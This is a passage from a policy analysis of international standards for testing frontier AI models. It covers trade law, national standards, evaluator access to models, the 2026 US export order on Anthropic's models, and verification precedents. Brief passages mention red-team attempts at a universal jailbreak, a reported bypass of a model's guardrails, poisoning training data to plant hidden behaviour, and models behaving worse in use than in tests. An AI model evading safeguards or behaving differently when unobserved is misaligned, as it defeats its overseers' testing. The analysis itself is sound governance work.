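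Another part of the ruling could affect a government that considers its test voluntary. American shops could legally sell tuna without the dolphin-safe label, but the Appellate Body treated the labelling rules as a technical regulation because they set the only conditions on which anyone could describe tuna as dolphin-safe. The same reasoning might apply if a government allowed untested models on the market but reserved a phrase such as "cyber-safe" for models that passed its test.

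### Whether a frontier model is a good

The TBT Agreement expressly excludes services, and most people use frontier models as a service. The model runs in the developer's data centre, and customers send it requests over the internet.

Services have their own treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which is weaker on this point. Where a country has promised to open a service sector, it may not use technical standards to undermine that promise. When other members judge whether it has done so, they must take account of any international standards it applies, but they cannot require it to apply any. The GATS uses the same definition of an international body, one open to all WTO members, so the Network's guide would have no greater standing under it.

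The TBT Agreement applies to a model built into a car, a robot or a medical device, because the model is part of a good. It is unclear whether the agreement covers downloaded weights, because WTO members have never settled whether a digital download is a good or a service. As a precaution, the EU notified the draft AI Act to other members under the agreement in 2021. Developers mostly keep the most capable models on their own computers, so the agreement, which contains the strongest duty to use international standards, is least certain to apply to them.

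### The security exceptions

Even where the TBT Agreement applies, governments can invoke national security in several ways. It is one of the legitimate objectives for which a country may depart from an international standard, and under Article 5.4 it is also a reason for using a different testing procedure. Under Article 10, no member has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. This exemption would cover the contents of a test on biological weapons, and perhaps the scores.

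The main WTO treaty on goods has a broader exception for a state's essential security interests. In 2019 a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia ruled that governments cannot invoke it entirely as they please, and that the panel could decide for itself whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations. The United States has never accepted this. When panels ruled in 2022 that its steel and aluminium tariffs had not been imposed during a war or such an emergency, it appealed.

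That appeal remains undecided because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can now block the ruling by appealing. The EU, China and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals instead, so a dispute between the EU and China over AI standards could still reach a binding decision. The United States has not joined that agreement.

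WTO dispute settlement was slow even when it worked. Peru waited 18 months for the final ruling on sardines, and Mexico's dispute over tuna lasted ten years, through several versions of the American rules. If an unlawful test kept a frontier model out of a foreign market, the developer would probably retire the model before its home government won the case.

### China's wireless standard

China's attempt to replace the security part of Wi-Fi shows what happens when a large country promotes its own standard against an international one. In May 2003 it issued a national standard for wireless networks with a security protocol called WAPI. China had a respectable technical reason, since the international standard relied on a protocol with well-known flaws. But the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes Wi-Fi's technical standards, was close to finishing a replacement,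 802.11i.

From December 2003, China required wireless equipment sold in the country to use WAPI, with a transition period until 1 June 2004. The encryption algorithm was secret, and the government gave it to only about two dozen Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers had to work with one of these companies, some of which were competitors, and feared they would have to reveal their own designs.

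Three members of President George W. Bush's cabinet wrote to the Chinese government in March 2004 to object. Intel said it would not meet the deadline. At trade talks in Washington in April, Vice Premier Wu Yi agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. The American government never brought a WTO case, though it could have argued that 802.11i was an international standard whose completion was imminent.

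China then asked ISO and IEC to approve WAPI, which was competing with 802.11i. The process was bitter. Some Chinese delegates did not get American visas in time for a meeting in Florida, and a Chinese delegation later walked out of another in Frankfurt. In March 2006 the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China appealed without success, tried again in 2009 and abandoned the project in 2011.

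WAPI survived inside China. From 2006 government buyers had to prefer equipment that supported it. In 2009 regulators began to approve mobile phones with Wi-Fi, but only if they also supported WAPI. The first iPhones officially sold in China that year had no Wi-Fi, and a version with both protocols followed in 2010. In 2021 ISO and IEC added WAPI's encryption algorithm, by then public and known as SM4, to an international standard.

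The rival standard mostly made manufacturers support an additional protocol. It did not block the international standard, even in China, where people went on using ordinary Wi-Fi. A second AI test might do similarly little harm if it only produced another score. It would do more harm if a developer had to change the model to pass, because testers in different countries would then be examining different versions.

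The algorithm's secrecy was a particular obstacle because foreign engineers could not check its security and foreign companies could not use it without a Chinese partner. A government that keeps its AI tests secret will have similar trouble persuading other countries to adopt them.

### Why Europe wanted its own AI standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ISO and IEC published their management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, that December, but the EU did not treat it as a substitute for its own standards.

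ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of the objectives itself, whereas the AI Act is concerned with whether a particular system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company could run its AI work in an orderly way, be certified under the standard and still sell a system that discriminates against job applicants. Roberts and Ziosi cite a study that found international standards inadequate for several of the Act's requirements.

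The EU also has much more influence over European standards than over international ones. Hennessy and Mügge studied official documents and interviewed ten people, mostly off the record. They found that the Commission can set legal conditions for the European standards bodies, help fund them, and deny legal effect to a standard that does not match the law. In SC 42, the Commission may take part in discussions but has no vote. Since 2022, only national standards bodies may decide on the European standards that the Commission requests. The Commission wanted this change because it thought some multinational companies had too many votes, especially at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

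For AI, the Commission has gone further and sent officials to follow the drafting, "much more than usual" in its own words. Some members of the European committee said officials had intervened when drafts departed from the Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this evidence with caution but warn that such interference could damage the standing of European standards in general.

The split with ISO and IEC is partial. In November 2025, about 20 of the 82 AI standards that SC 42 had published or was writing overlapped with the European programme. Under long-standing agreements, CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO and IEC standards with or without changes. The EU has done so where the international text suits its law and has written its own where it does not, which is roughly what Article 2.4 allows. A country that complained about the EU's refusal to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 alone would have to prove that the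 standard was an effective and appropriate way to protect fundamental rights, and would probably fail.

The EU's independent approach to standards has caused delays. The Commission wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In November 2025, they had 40 AI projects finished or in progress, 31 of them intended to have legal effect, and a committee of more than 1,000 experts. That month, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

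These standards mainly concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not frontier models. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on its code of practice, which leaves much of the testing method open. The EU therefore has no formal frontier testing standard to give up in favour of an international one.

### China's numerical tests

China's AI standards contain more exact figures. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee published safety requirements for generative AI services, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a provider needs at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk. Testers give the model a sample of 1,000, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it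 should answer.

The Chinese national standard is formally voluntary, but regulators expect this kind of assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, so a provider can't easily ignore the standard.

The test combines a method with a threshold, and both reflect Chinese politics. The listed risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, which many countries would recognise, but also content that undermines state power or violates "core socialist values". This list would be difficult to turn into an international standard. The test also deals mainly with what a chatbot tells the public, so a model could pass and still be dangerously good at breaking into networks.

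The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework is more relevant to frontier testing. The second version, from September 2025, covers loss of human control and the use of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It gives principles for dealing with these risks but sets no test score at which a developer must stop. China has therefore not committed to a national frontier test that conflicts with the Network's methods.

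That could change because, according to Hennessy and Mügge, the Chinese government explicitly wants to make the rules in standards bodies rather than follow those made by others. If it acts as it did with WAPI, it will bring its own proposals to ISO and IEC, but may also keep using them at home if they are rejected.

### An American framework that few people have read

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary programme for testing frontier models before release. Companies could give the government access for up to 30 days, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. It covers models' offensive cyber capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

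The administration did not publish its voluntary AI testing framework. It also did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using them, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

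There are good reasons to hide the questions in a test of hacking ability, but the number of attempts, the computing limit and the scoring rule are less sensitive. Unless these are published, a British tester can't run a comparable test and a foreign government can't tell what an American result means. A secret review framework also gives companies that have seen it an advantage over those that have not. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published, and the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

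The American testing institute, CAISSI, might have made up for some of this secrecy, but it had also stopped publishing its research on models. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the institute still had no permanent leader. Its director had been hired and fired within days in April, and his successor had resigned a few months later.

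This secrecy conflicts with the US government's aim of making American standards dominant. The principles of 2000 require transparency, so an unpublished framework could not qualify as an international standard, and other countries cannot copy a framework they have not seen. For now, the Network's guide, which is based on NIST's public draft, is a much better way to spread American influence.

### Plans for a US-led standard

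Company leaders have offered Washington more ambitious plans. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. The body would test models for cyber and biological risks and for deception. He wanted it working by the end of the year, according to TechCentral.

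At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement would apply to models from any country, with or without published weights.

Hassabis hoped that the American effort would be "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards", as quoted in ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. The plan gave other governments little reason to agree. TechCentral, a South African publication, pointed out that no African government would have a say in which models reached its market. Hassabis also did not explain how the body would get Chinese developers to submit their models, beyond the threat of losing American customers.

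Once the tests became compulsory, the United States would have a technical regulation under trade law, at least for models that count as goods. Other countries could then ask why it had not used a relevant ISO standard, if one existed. No ISO standard for frontier tests currently exists, so the first large country to act would be free to choose its own method.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed or at least welcomed the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves American medicines. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that international standards bodies in finance had worked because non-compliance carried real penalties,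 and that a standard without them was only a suggestion.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls for complementary national and international standards, with the United States in the lead. The standards would cover capability tests, human oversight of automated AI research, and incident reporting on a common severity scale. The company warned that differing national rules could fragment evaluations, according to Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*.

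This plan concedes more to national sovereignty than Hassabis's does. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) explains that national governments would decide whether and how to put the standards into law. The standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Those limits would make the plan easier for governments to accept, but they would also suit a developer that wanted no one to be able to stop a release.

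By early December, neither plan had visibly produced a standard. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had suggested that the industry and the administration might soon converge on a regulator like FINRA. There was no public sign that Hassabis's body had started work. OpenAI wanted the administration to take the lead among other governments, but the administration had not done so, and in October it declined to join the G7 testing group.

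The White House accord of 29 September relies on companies to police themselves. It is a one-page voluntary agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA reported that the signatories, meeting officials on 3 December, set an end-of-January target for independent board committees to review compliance. The timetable did not include a common test, so six companies could each use a different method to meet it.

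Congress might still create a compulsory national test. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department that would set up an evaluation system and could block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release. Any of the three would give the United States such a test, but none had become law.

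### When a national standard becomes international

National standards often become international ones by an ordinary vote. Britain published BS 7799, on managing information security, in 1995. ISO and IEC adopted its first part in 2000 and turned the second into ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005, and companies around the world now seek certification to that standard. The IEEE likewise wrote 802.11i before ISO and IEC approved it.

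In both cases the text was public and companies in several countries already wanted to use it. ISO and IEC then gave it a status its authors could not give it. A NIST method that followed this route would become a starting point for regulations in Europe and China under Article 2.4, so the United States has good reason to bring one to SC 42 early. The British and American governments' plans to turn current practice into formal standards fit this pattern.

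A standard can also spread without a vote. If nearly every leading developer is American and tests its models by an American method, foreign customers will get test results based on that method whether or not their governments chose it. Other countries could find this convenient and still resent it. They would not be legally required to use the method, but they would have no say in revising it, and the American government could change it from one model to the next.

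### Drafting time and the pace of models

Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. If, for illustration, the length of task a frontier model can complete doubled every six months, it would increase eightfold during an 18-month project and 64-fold during a 36-month one. Test tasks that were suitably difficult at the first meeting would be far too easy by the time the standard was published.

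Wider participation makes a standard more legitimate but can delay it further. In interviews, some experts complained that new participants reopened questions that a committee had nearly settled. One thought that a newcomer needed more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. SC 42 had 39 participating members in August 2024 and, according to Hennessy and Mügge, 51 in November 2025.

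ISO and IEC have quicker procedures, including one for approving a specification that an outside organisation has already written. Roberts and Ziosi think these are still too slow for frontier AI, and that lighter scrutiny could let companies write the rules to suit themselves. They would therefore leave the "leading edge" to partners such as the safety institutes and industry consortia, which could supply the current tasks for a more general formal standard.

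The internet's basic standards are an even more radical precedent, because ISO tried to write them and lost to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a newer and more flexible group. But companies needed common internet standards so that their machines could communicate, whereas safety standards rarely spread without outside pressure. Formal standards are also easier for governments to use in law. Roberts and Ziosi therefore reject replacing the formal bodies altogether.

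Trade law complicates their proposal because it favours slow standards bodies. Under *US–Tuna II*, a standard written by ten institutes or a group of companies counts as international only if the group is open to all WTO members. SC 42 meets that condition but works too slowly to keep up with the models. If it left all the important details to the institutes, a country that disliked those details could follow the general ISO standard and set its own number of attempts.

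ISO already has a way to update parts of a standard without another full vote. A maintenance agency updates the list of two-letter country codes in ISO 3166, and it added South Sudan after the country's independence in 2011. SC 42 could publish the rules for a sound cyber test and appoint a similar agency, with experts from the institutes, to replace tasks that became too easy for new models. Choosing tasks would be more contentious than assigning country codes, though even those cause arguments because ISO lists Taiwan as a province of China. The members of SC 42 would have to decide who ran the agency and who could see the secret questions, and both the United States and China would want a say.

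## Access to models and outside inspection

Even if SC 42 published a good cyber test and every government adopted it, a tester in London would still need access to a model to run it on. For most of the leading models, that means asking an American company and, as of 2026, the American government too.

Refusing access is the easiest way for one state to defeat a standard. It would need allies to stop a draft in SC 42, but it can keep a model within its borders without their support, and other states cannot overrule that decision by vote.

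### What each level of access shows

An evaluator can use a model through its public interface, as any customer does. This tests the model together with its safeguards, which can hide the model's capabilities in a cyber test.

Anthropic's Fable 5 is a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra guardrails for the public (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Someone who gets past the guardrails has something close to Mythos 5, so a low score for Fable 5 on a hacking test would be a poor guide to the harm it could do.

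| Access | What the evaluator can do | What a standard could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests as a customer would | How the product behaves, and whether its safeguards resist the attacks tried |
| Version without safeguards | Run the same tests without refusals | The most the model can do, and so what someone who got past the safeguards could do |
| Internal records | Read training records, usage logs, incident reports and the company's own test results, and question staff | Whether the model had seen the test questions, whether the company reported only its best results, and whether it follows its own safety rules |
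| Weights | Run, copy and retrain the model on the evaluator's own computers | What a thief could turn the model into, and whether a score holds up without the developer's help |

Safeguards that pass a long test may still fail in use. If evaluators try 300 different attacks and all of them fail, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, someone who tried another 300 would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

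Before it released Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of tasks. The company still expected someone to find one eventually.

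Internal records can help answer questions that prompting cannot, such as whether a model behaves worse in ordinary use than in tests. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked for access to such records in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. Evaluators would be free to publish their findings after a time-limited redaction of sensitive material.

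None of the letter's conditions concerns nationality, so a company could meet them all while admitting only American evaluators. That would do little for the German or Indian government.

Holding a model's weights gives a tester the most independence, because the tester can keep its test questions private. A tester who works through the developer's computers has to send the developer those questions. But a developer that hands over the weights has to trust the tester with its most valuable asset.

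For a common cyber test with a threshold, evaluators would need access to at least the version of the model without safeguards. The developer could keep the weights, but a dishonest developer might then submit one model and sell another. To prevent this, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the file that the evaluators tested. An inspector could check that the file in use has the same fingerprint, but would need permission to enter the data centre.

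### Reasons for refusing

The risk of theft is the best reason for withholding weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created the first export control on the weights of advanced models, under which the government would by default refuse licences for most destinations. Kurosaki treats this as an official finding that national security required control over the spread of weights, even though the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. An intruder with access to the training system could also corrupt the data so that the model learned hidden, malicious behaviour. Evaluators only need to read that data, so a company could give them read-only access.

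Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Internal records may reveal how a developer trained its model. Even the public interface allows distillation, in which a competitor sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. A cyber test with 500 attempts would probably be of little use for distillation, and a contract could forbid distillation.

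Governments also withhold models for strategic advantage. Trump's remark that a leading country does not "open it up" applies to model access more than to any other part of a testing standard. Precautions such as a guarded room or a ban on copying can reduce the risk of theft, but they do not address a government's wish to keep foreigners from knowing how capable the model is.

### The order of 12 June 2026

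The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and disabled both models for everyone.

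Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's guardrails. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down. But the letter gave no details of the danger, and six weeks later Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claim.

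The government therefore withdrew a model worldwide without citing a published test or threshold. Its export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The Commerce Department based the order on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, though the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. Under both, remote use of a model counts as an export. If that is correct, a British evaluator who types a question into an American model may need an American licence to receive the answer.

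The department itself had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have this power. The Harvard essay points out that a user of Fable never sees its weights or source code, and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the technology. Handing over the weights probably would count as a release.

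An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the question unresolved.

Lutnick began easing the restrictions on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable returned the next day with reduced usage limits for the first week. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It was unclear what the company had changed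 to satisfy the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Like Anthropic, OpenAI was affected that month. At the White House's request, it at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, but it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

### The lesson other governments drew

British officials had helped to test Fable before its release, but neither this nor being an ally gave Britain a right to keep using it. Outlook Business relayed a Bloomberg report that two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept their access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could not gain access despite being invited.

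The European Commission warned that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts backed by investment in data centres and credible trade threats. In India, the shutdown prompted proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year to build domestic AI (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*).

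In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada develops the bargaining approach in more detail. She proposes raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5 percent to 20 percent within five years, partly by attracting American companies. Those companies would guarantee access to their frontier models in return for sites and electricity. She also proposes that middle powers negotiate together, since the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, South Korea makes memory chips and Norway has plenty of energy.

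European businesses were less alarmed than their governments. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's CNRS, said in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most firms still put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. Their reluctance to switch suppliers weakens the threat to buy elsewhere, one of the few things Europe could use to get access for its testers.

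Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that unpredictable US policy undermines safety and governance worldwide. For a testing standard, unpredictability may do more damage than a strict rule would. A foreign institute can plan around a thirty-day wait for each model, but it can't easily hire specialists and build test ranges for models it may lose access to without warning.

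### What British testers can reach

AISI has no legal right to examine American models and relies on voluntary agreements with their developers. In autumn 2026, its access varied from one release to the next.

| Model | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Helped to test the safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Tested the model |
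| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | Reportedly withheld until American officials had tested them |

Mythos 5.1 was the first model that Anthropic released without including AISI in its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model when it came out. The Network's other members outside the United States therefore had no access at release either.

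It is unclear who made that decision. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* relays a Financial Times report that some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the White House had asked Anthropic to keep the model in the United States. The evidence of a government request is stronger for the releases of 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites Politico's sources, who said that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended this as the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early test of Astra is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless American authorities had already finished testing the model.

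The White House relented in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped secure the agreement. By then AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan would not promise that this would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

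Britain regained access through a minister's persistence and a royal occasion. It also has the best-funded institute of its kind, whose findings are useful to American companies. Kenya, which belongs to the same Network, has much less to offer in a private negotiation. The British government wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. If access depends on each country's relations with Washington, most countries will have to accept the results of tests under any such standard without being able to check them.

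### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models, like those in the Network's first two joint exercises, avoid most of these difficulties. They also allow institutes to test models from rival countries. In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which it could do without Beijing's permission because the Chinese company had published the weights. It reported that AI agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions. The institute has a mandate to promote American AI, so a sceptic might want to check this result. A laboratory in China or India can do so for the DeepSeek models, but it could not examine the closed American models in the same depth.

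Export law is also less of an obstacle. As the Harvard essay notes, American export rules make an exception for software that is already widely available. To prevent foreign tests of an open model, a state would have to stop the developer from publishing the weights.

But a test of downloaded weights comes too late to prevent their publication. If a laboratory in Tokyo finds that the model can break into hospital networks, criminals may already have copies. A standard for open models would need to require testing before publication, when the weights are still private and outsiders have to ask for access, as they do with Anthropic's models.

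### China's emissions and a gentler form of review

Governments have fought over outside checks before. Verification of China's greenhouse gas emissions was one of the most bitter disputes at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. China had promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020, and the United States wanted other countries to be able to verify the cuts. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton offered to help raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries if all the major economies agreed to be transparent. China replied that it would pay for its own measures and check them itself, and that intrusive foreign verification would infringe its sovereignty.

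The Copenhagen Accord contained a compromise both could accept. Developing countries would verify their own measures and report on them every two years, and other governments could follow up with "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. Full international verification would apply only to measures that had foreign support. A year later, the Cancún agreements added that the consultations and analysis would be non-intrusive and non-punitive.

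Article 13 of the Paris Agreement of 2015 kept these phrases but strengthened the duties attached to them. Its system must be "respectful of national sovereignty", but every party has to report its emissions, and technical experts review the reports. Under the detailed rules of 2018, the experts may not judge whether a country's target is ambitious enough. A developing country that says it lacks capacity can choose a remote review instead of a visit, and the experts may not question its reasons.

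China submitted its first report under this system at the end of 2024. In fifteen years it had gone from resisting foreign verification to accepting regular foreign review of its figures. The softer terms surely helped. Reviewers can find errors in China's emissions data, but they can't punish China or criticise its target.

A review of this kind depends heavily on what the government chooses to report. With gas emissions, outsiders can also measure the air. In 2019, scientists using measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of a global rise in CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, to eastern China without needing access to Chinese factories. A closed model produces no comparable evidence that outsiders could measure from abroad before its release.

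The Paris Agreement's division of labour suits AI better than its reliance on self-reporting. Foreign experts could use an American institute's records of every attempt to check whether it had followed the common method, without commenting on the threshold the United States had set. They would still have to trust that the model in the records was the one on sale. Soft terms don't guarantee participation either, and the United States left the agreement in January 2026.

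### Indonesia's virus samples

Since 1952, countries had sent influenza samples free of charge to laboratories in a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked the virus and chose strains for vaccines, which private companies then made and sold. By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking permission.

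Supari argued that Indonesia had a sovereign right to viruses found on its territory, and that rich countries would buy the vaccines while Indonesians went without. Her critics said she was endangering everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists could no longer track how the virus was changing. Both complaints had merit. When another influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, wealthy governments had already reserved most of the vaccine.

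WHO members did not agree on a Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework until May 2011. In it, they recognised states' sovereign rights over their biological resources and agreed that states should share samples promptly. A vaccine manufacturer that wants the samples signs a contract with the WHO and picks at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine or reserving 10 percent at affordable prices. The industry also pays half of the network's running costs, a share that came to about $28 million a year at the start.

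The framework does not legally bind governments, though the contracts bind companies. It covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. When WHO members adopted a broader pandemic agreement in May 2025, they left the terms for exchanging other pathogens and benefits to a later annex.

### The protocol the United States rejected

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a very large weapons programme. In 1995 the member states began negotiating a protocol to make cheating harder.

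Under the March 2001 draft, which was about 200 pages long, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and production plants, inspectors would visit some of them at random, and a state that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the text, even with changes. He argued that it would not give enough confidence that states were complying and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

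His technical objection was serious, because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a guilty laboratory could clean up before a visit. Supporters of the draft answered that declarations and visits would at least make cheating riskier and more expensive. The United States also objected on grounds of secrecy, and it had more than company formulas to protect. That September, the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects that inspectors might have asked about.

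In December 2001 the United States tried to end the mandate of the group negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the review conference adjourned for a year. Countries have not agreed on a protocol since. In September 2025 Trump told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but the convention still has no inspectors.

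### Which bargain suits AI

The results depended more on what inspectors would see and what the reluctant state would receive than on the strength of the objection, since all three governments cited sovereignty or national security. Reviewers of China's emissions learned little that was secret, and China gave up little by accepting them. Indonesia was asked for something valuable and got a promise of vaccines in return. The biological protocol would have exposed secrets and might have missed the weapons, and it offered the United States little that it wanted.

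Testing a finished model is easier than looking for a biological weapon, because the developer gives evaluators the model and they score it by running it, without having to search a site for something hidden. The main American argument against the biological weapons protocol in 2001, that inspection would prove little, is therefore much weaker for a cyber test, despite the flaws in the method. The argument remains strong when inspectors are searching for models that a state has not declared. Access to internal records is also likely to face the objection about business secrets that helped defeat the protocol.

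For models awaiting commercial release, an AI standard most resembles the virus case. Other countries want early access to something dangerous so that they can prepare defences, and the state that holds it wants to know what it will get in return. But this time the holder has the stronger bargaining position. Indonesia was poor and needed other countries' vaccines, while the United States already has the companies, most of the computing capacity and its own testing institute.

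Foreign governments still have something to offer developers. AISI finds flaws that developers would want to fix before criminals exploit them, and Europe has a large market and sites for data centres. Governments could also promise to recognise one another's test results, so that a developer would not need a new test in every country.

For AI, the most useful feature of the 2011 framework is that it settled the terms before the next emergency. Britain got access in October as a favour, which Washington can withdraw. A standing agreement would specify which institutes receive which version of a model, how long before release, and what the developer gets in return. American export officials would have to approve the agreement in advance, because otherwise another letter could override it overnight.

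The United States has accepted foreign inspectors before, on conditions. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it barred samples collected in the United States from being sent to foreign laboratories for analysis. Foreign testers of frontier models could work under a similar rule. They would bring their test questions to a secure site in the United States, run them on a version of the model without safeguards, and take home the scores but not the model.

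## Accepting another country's test results

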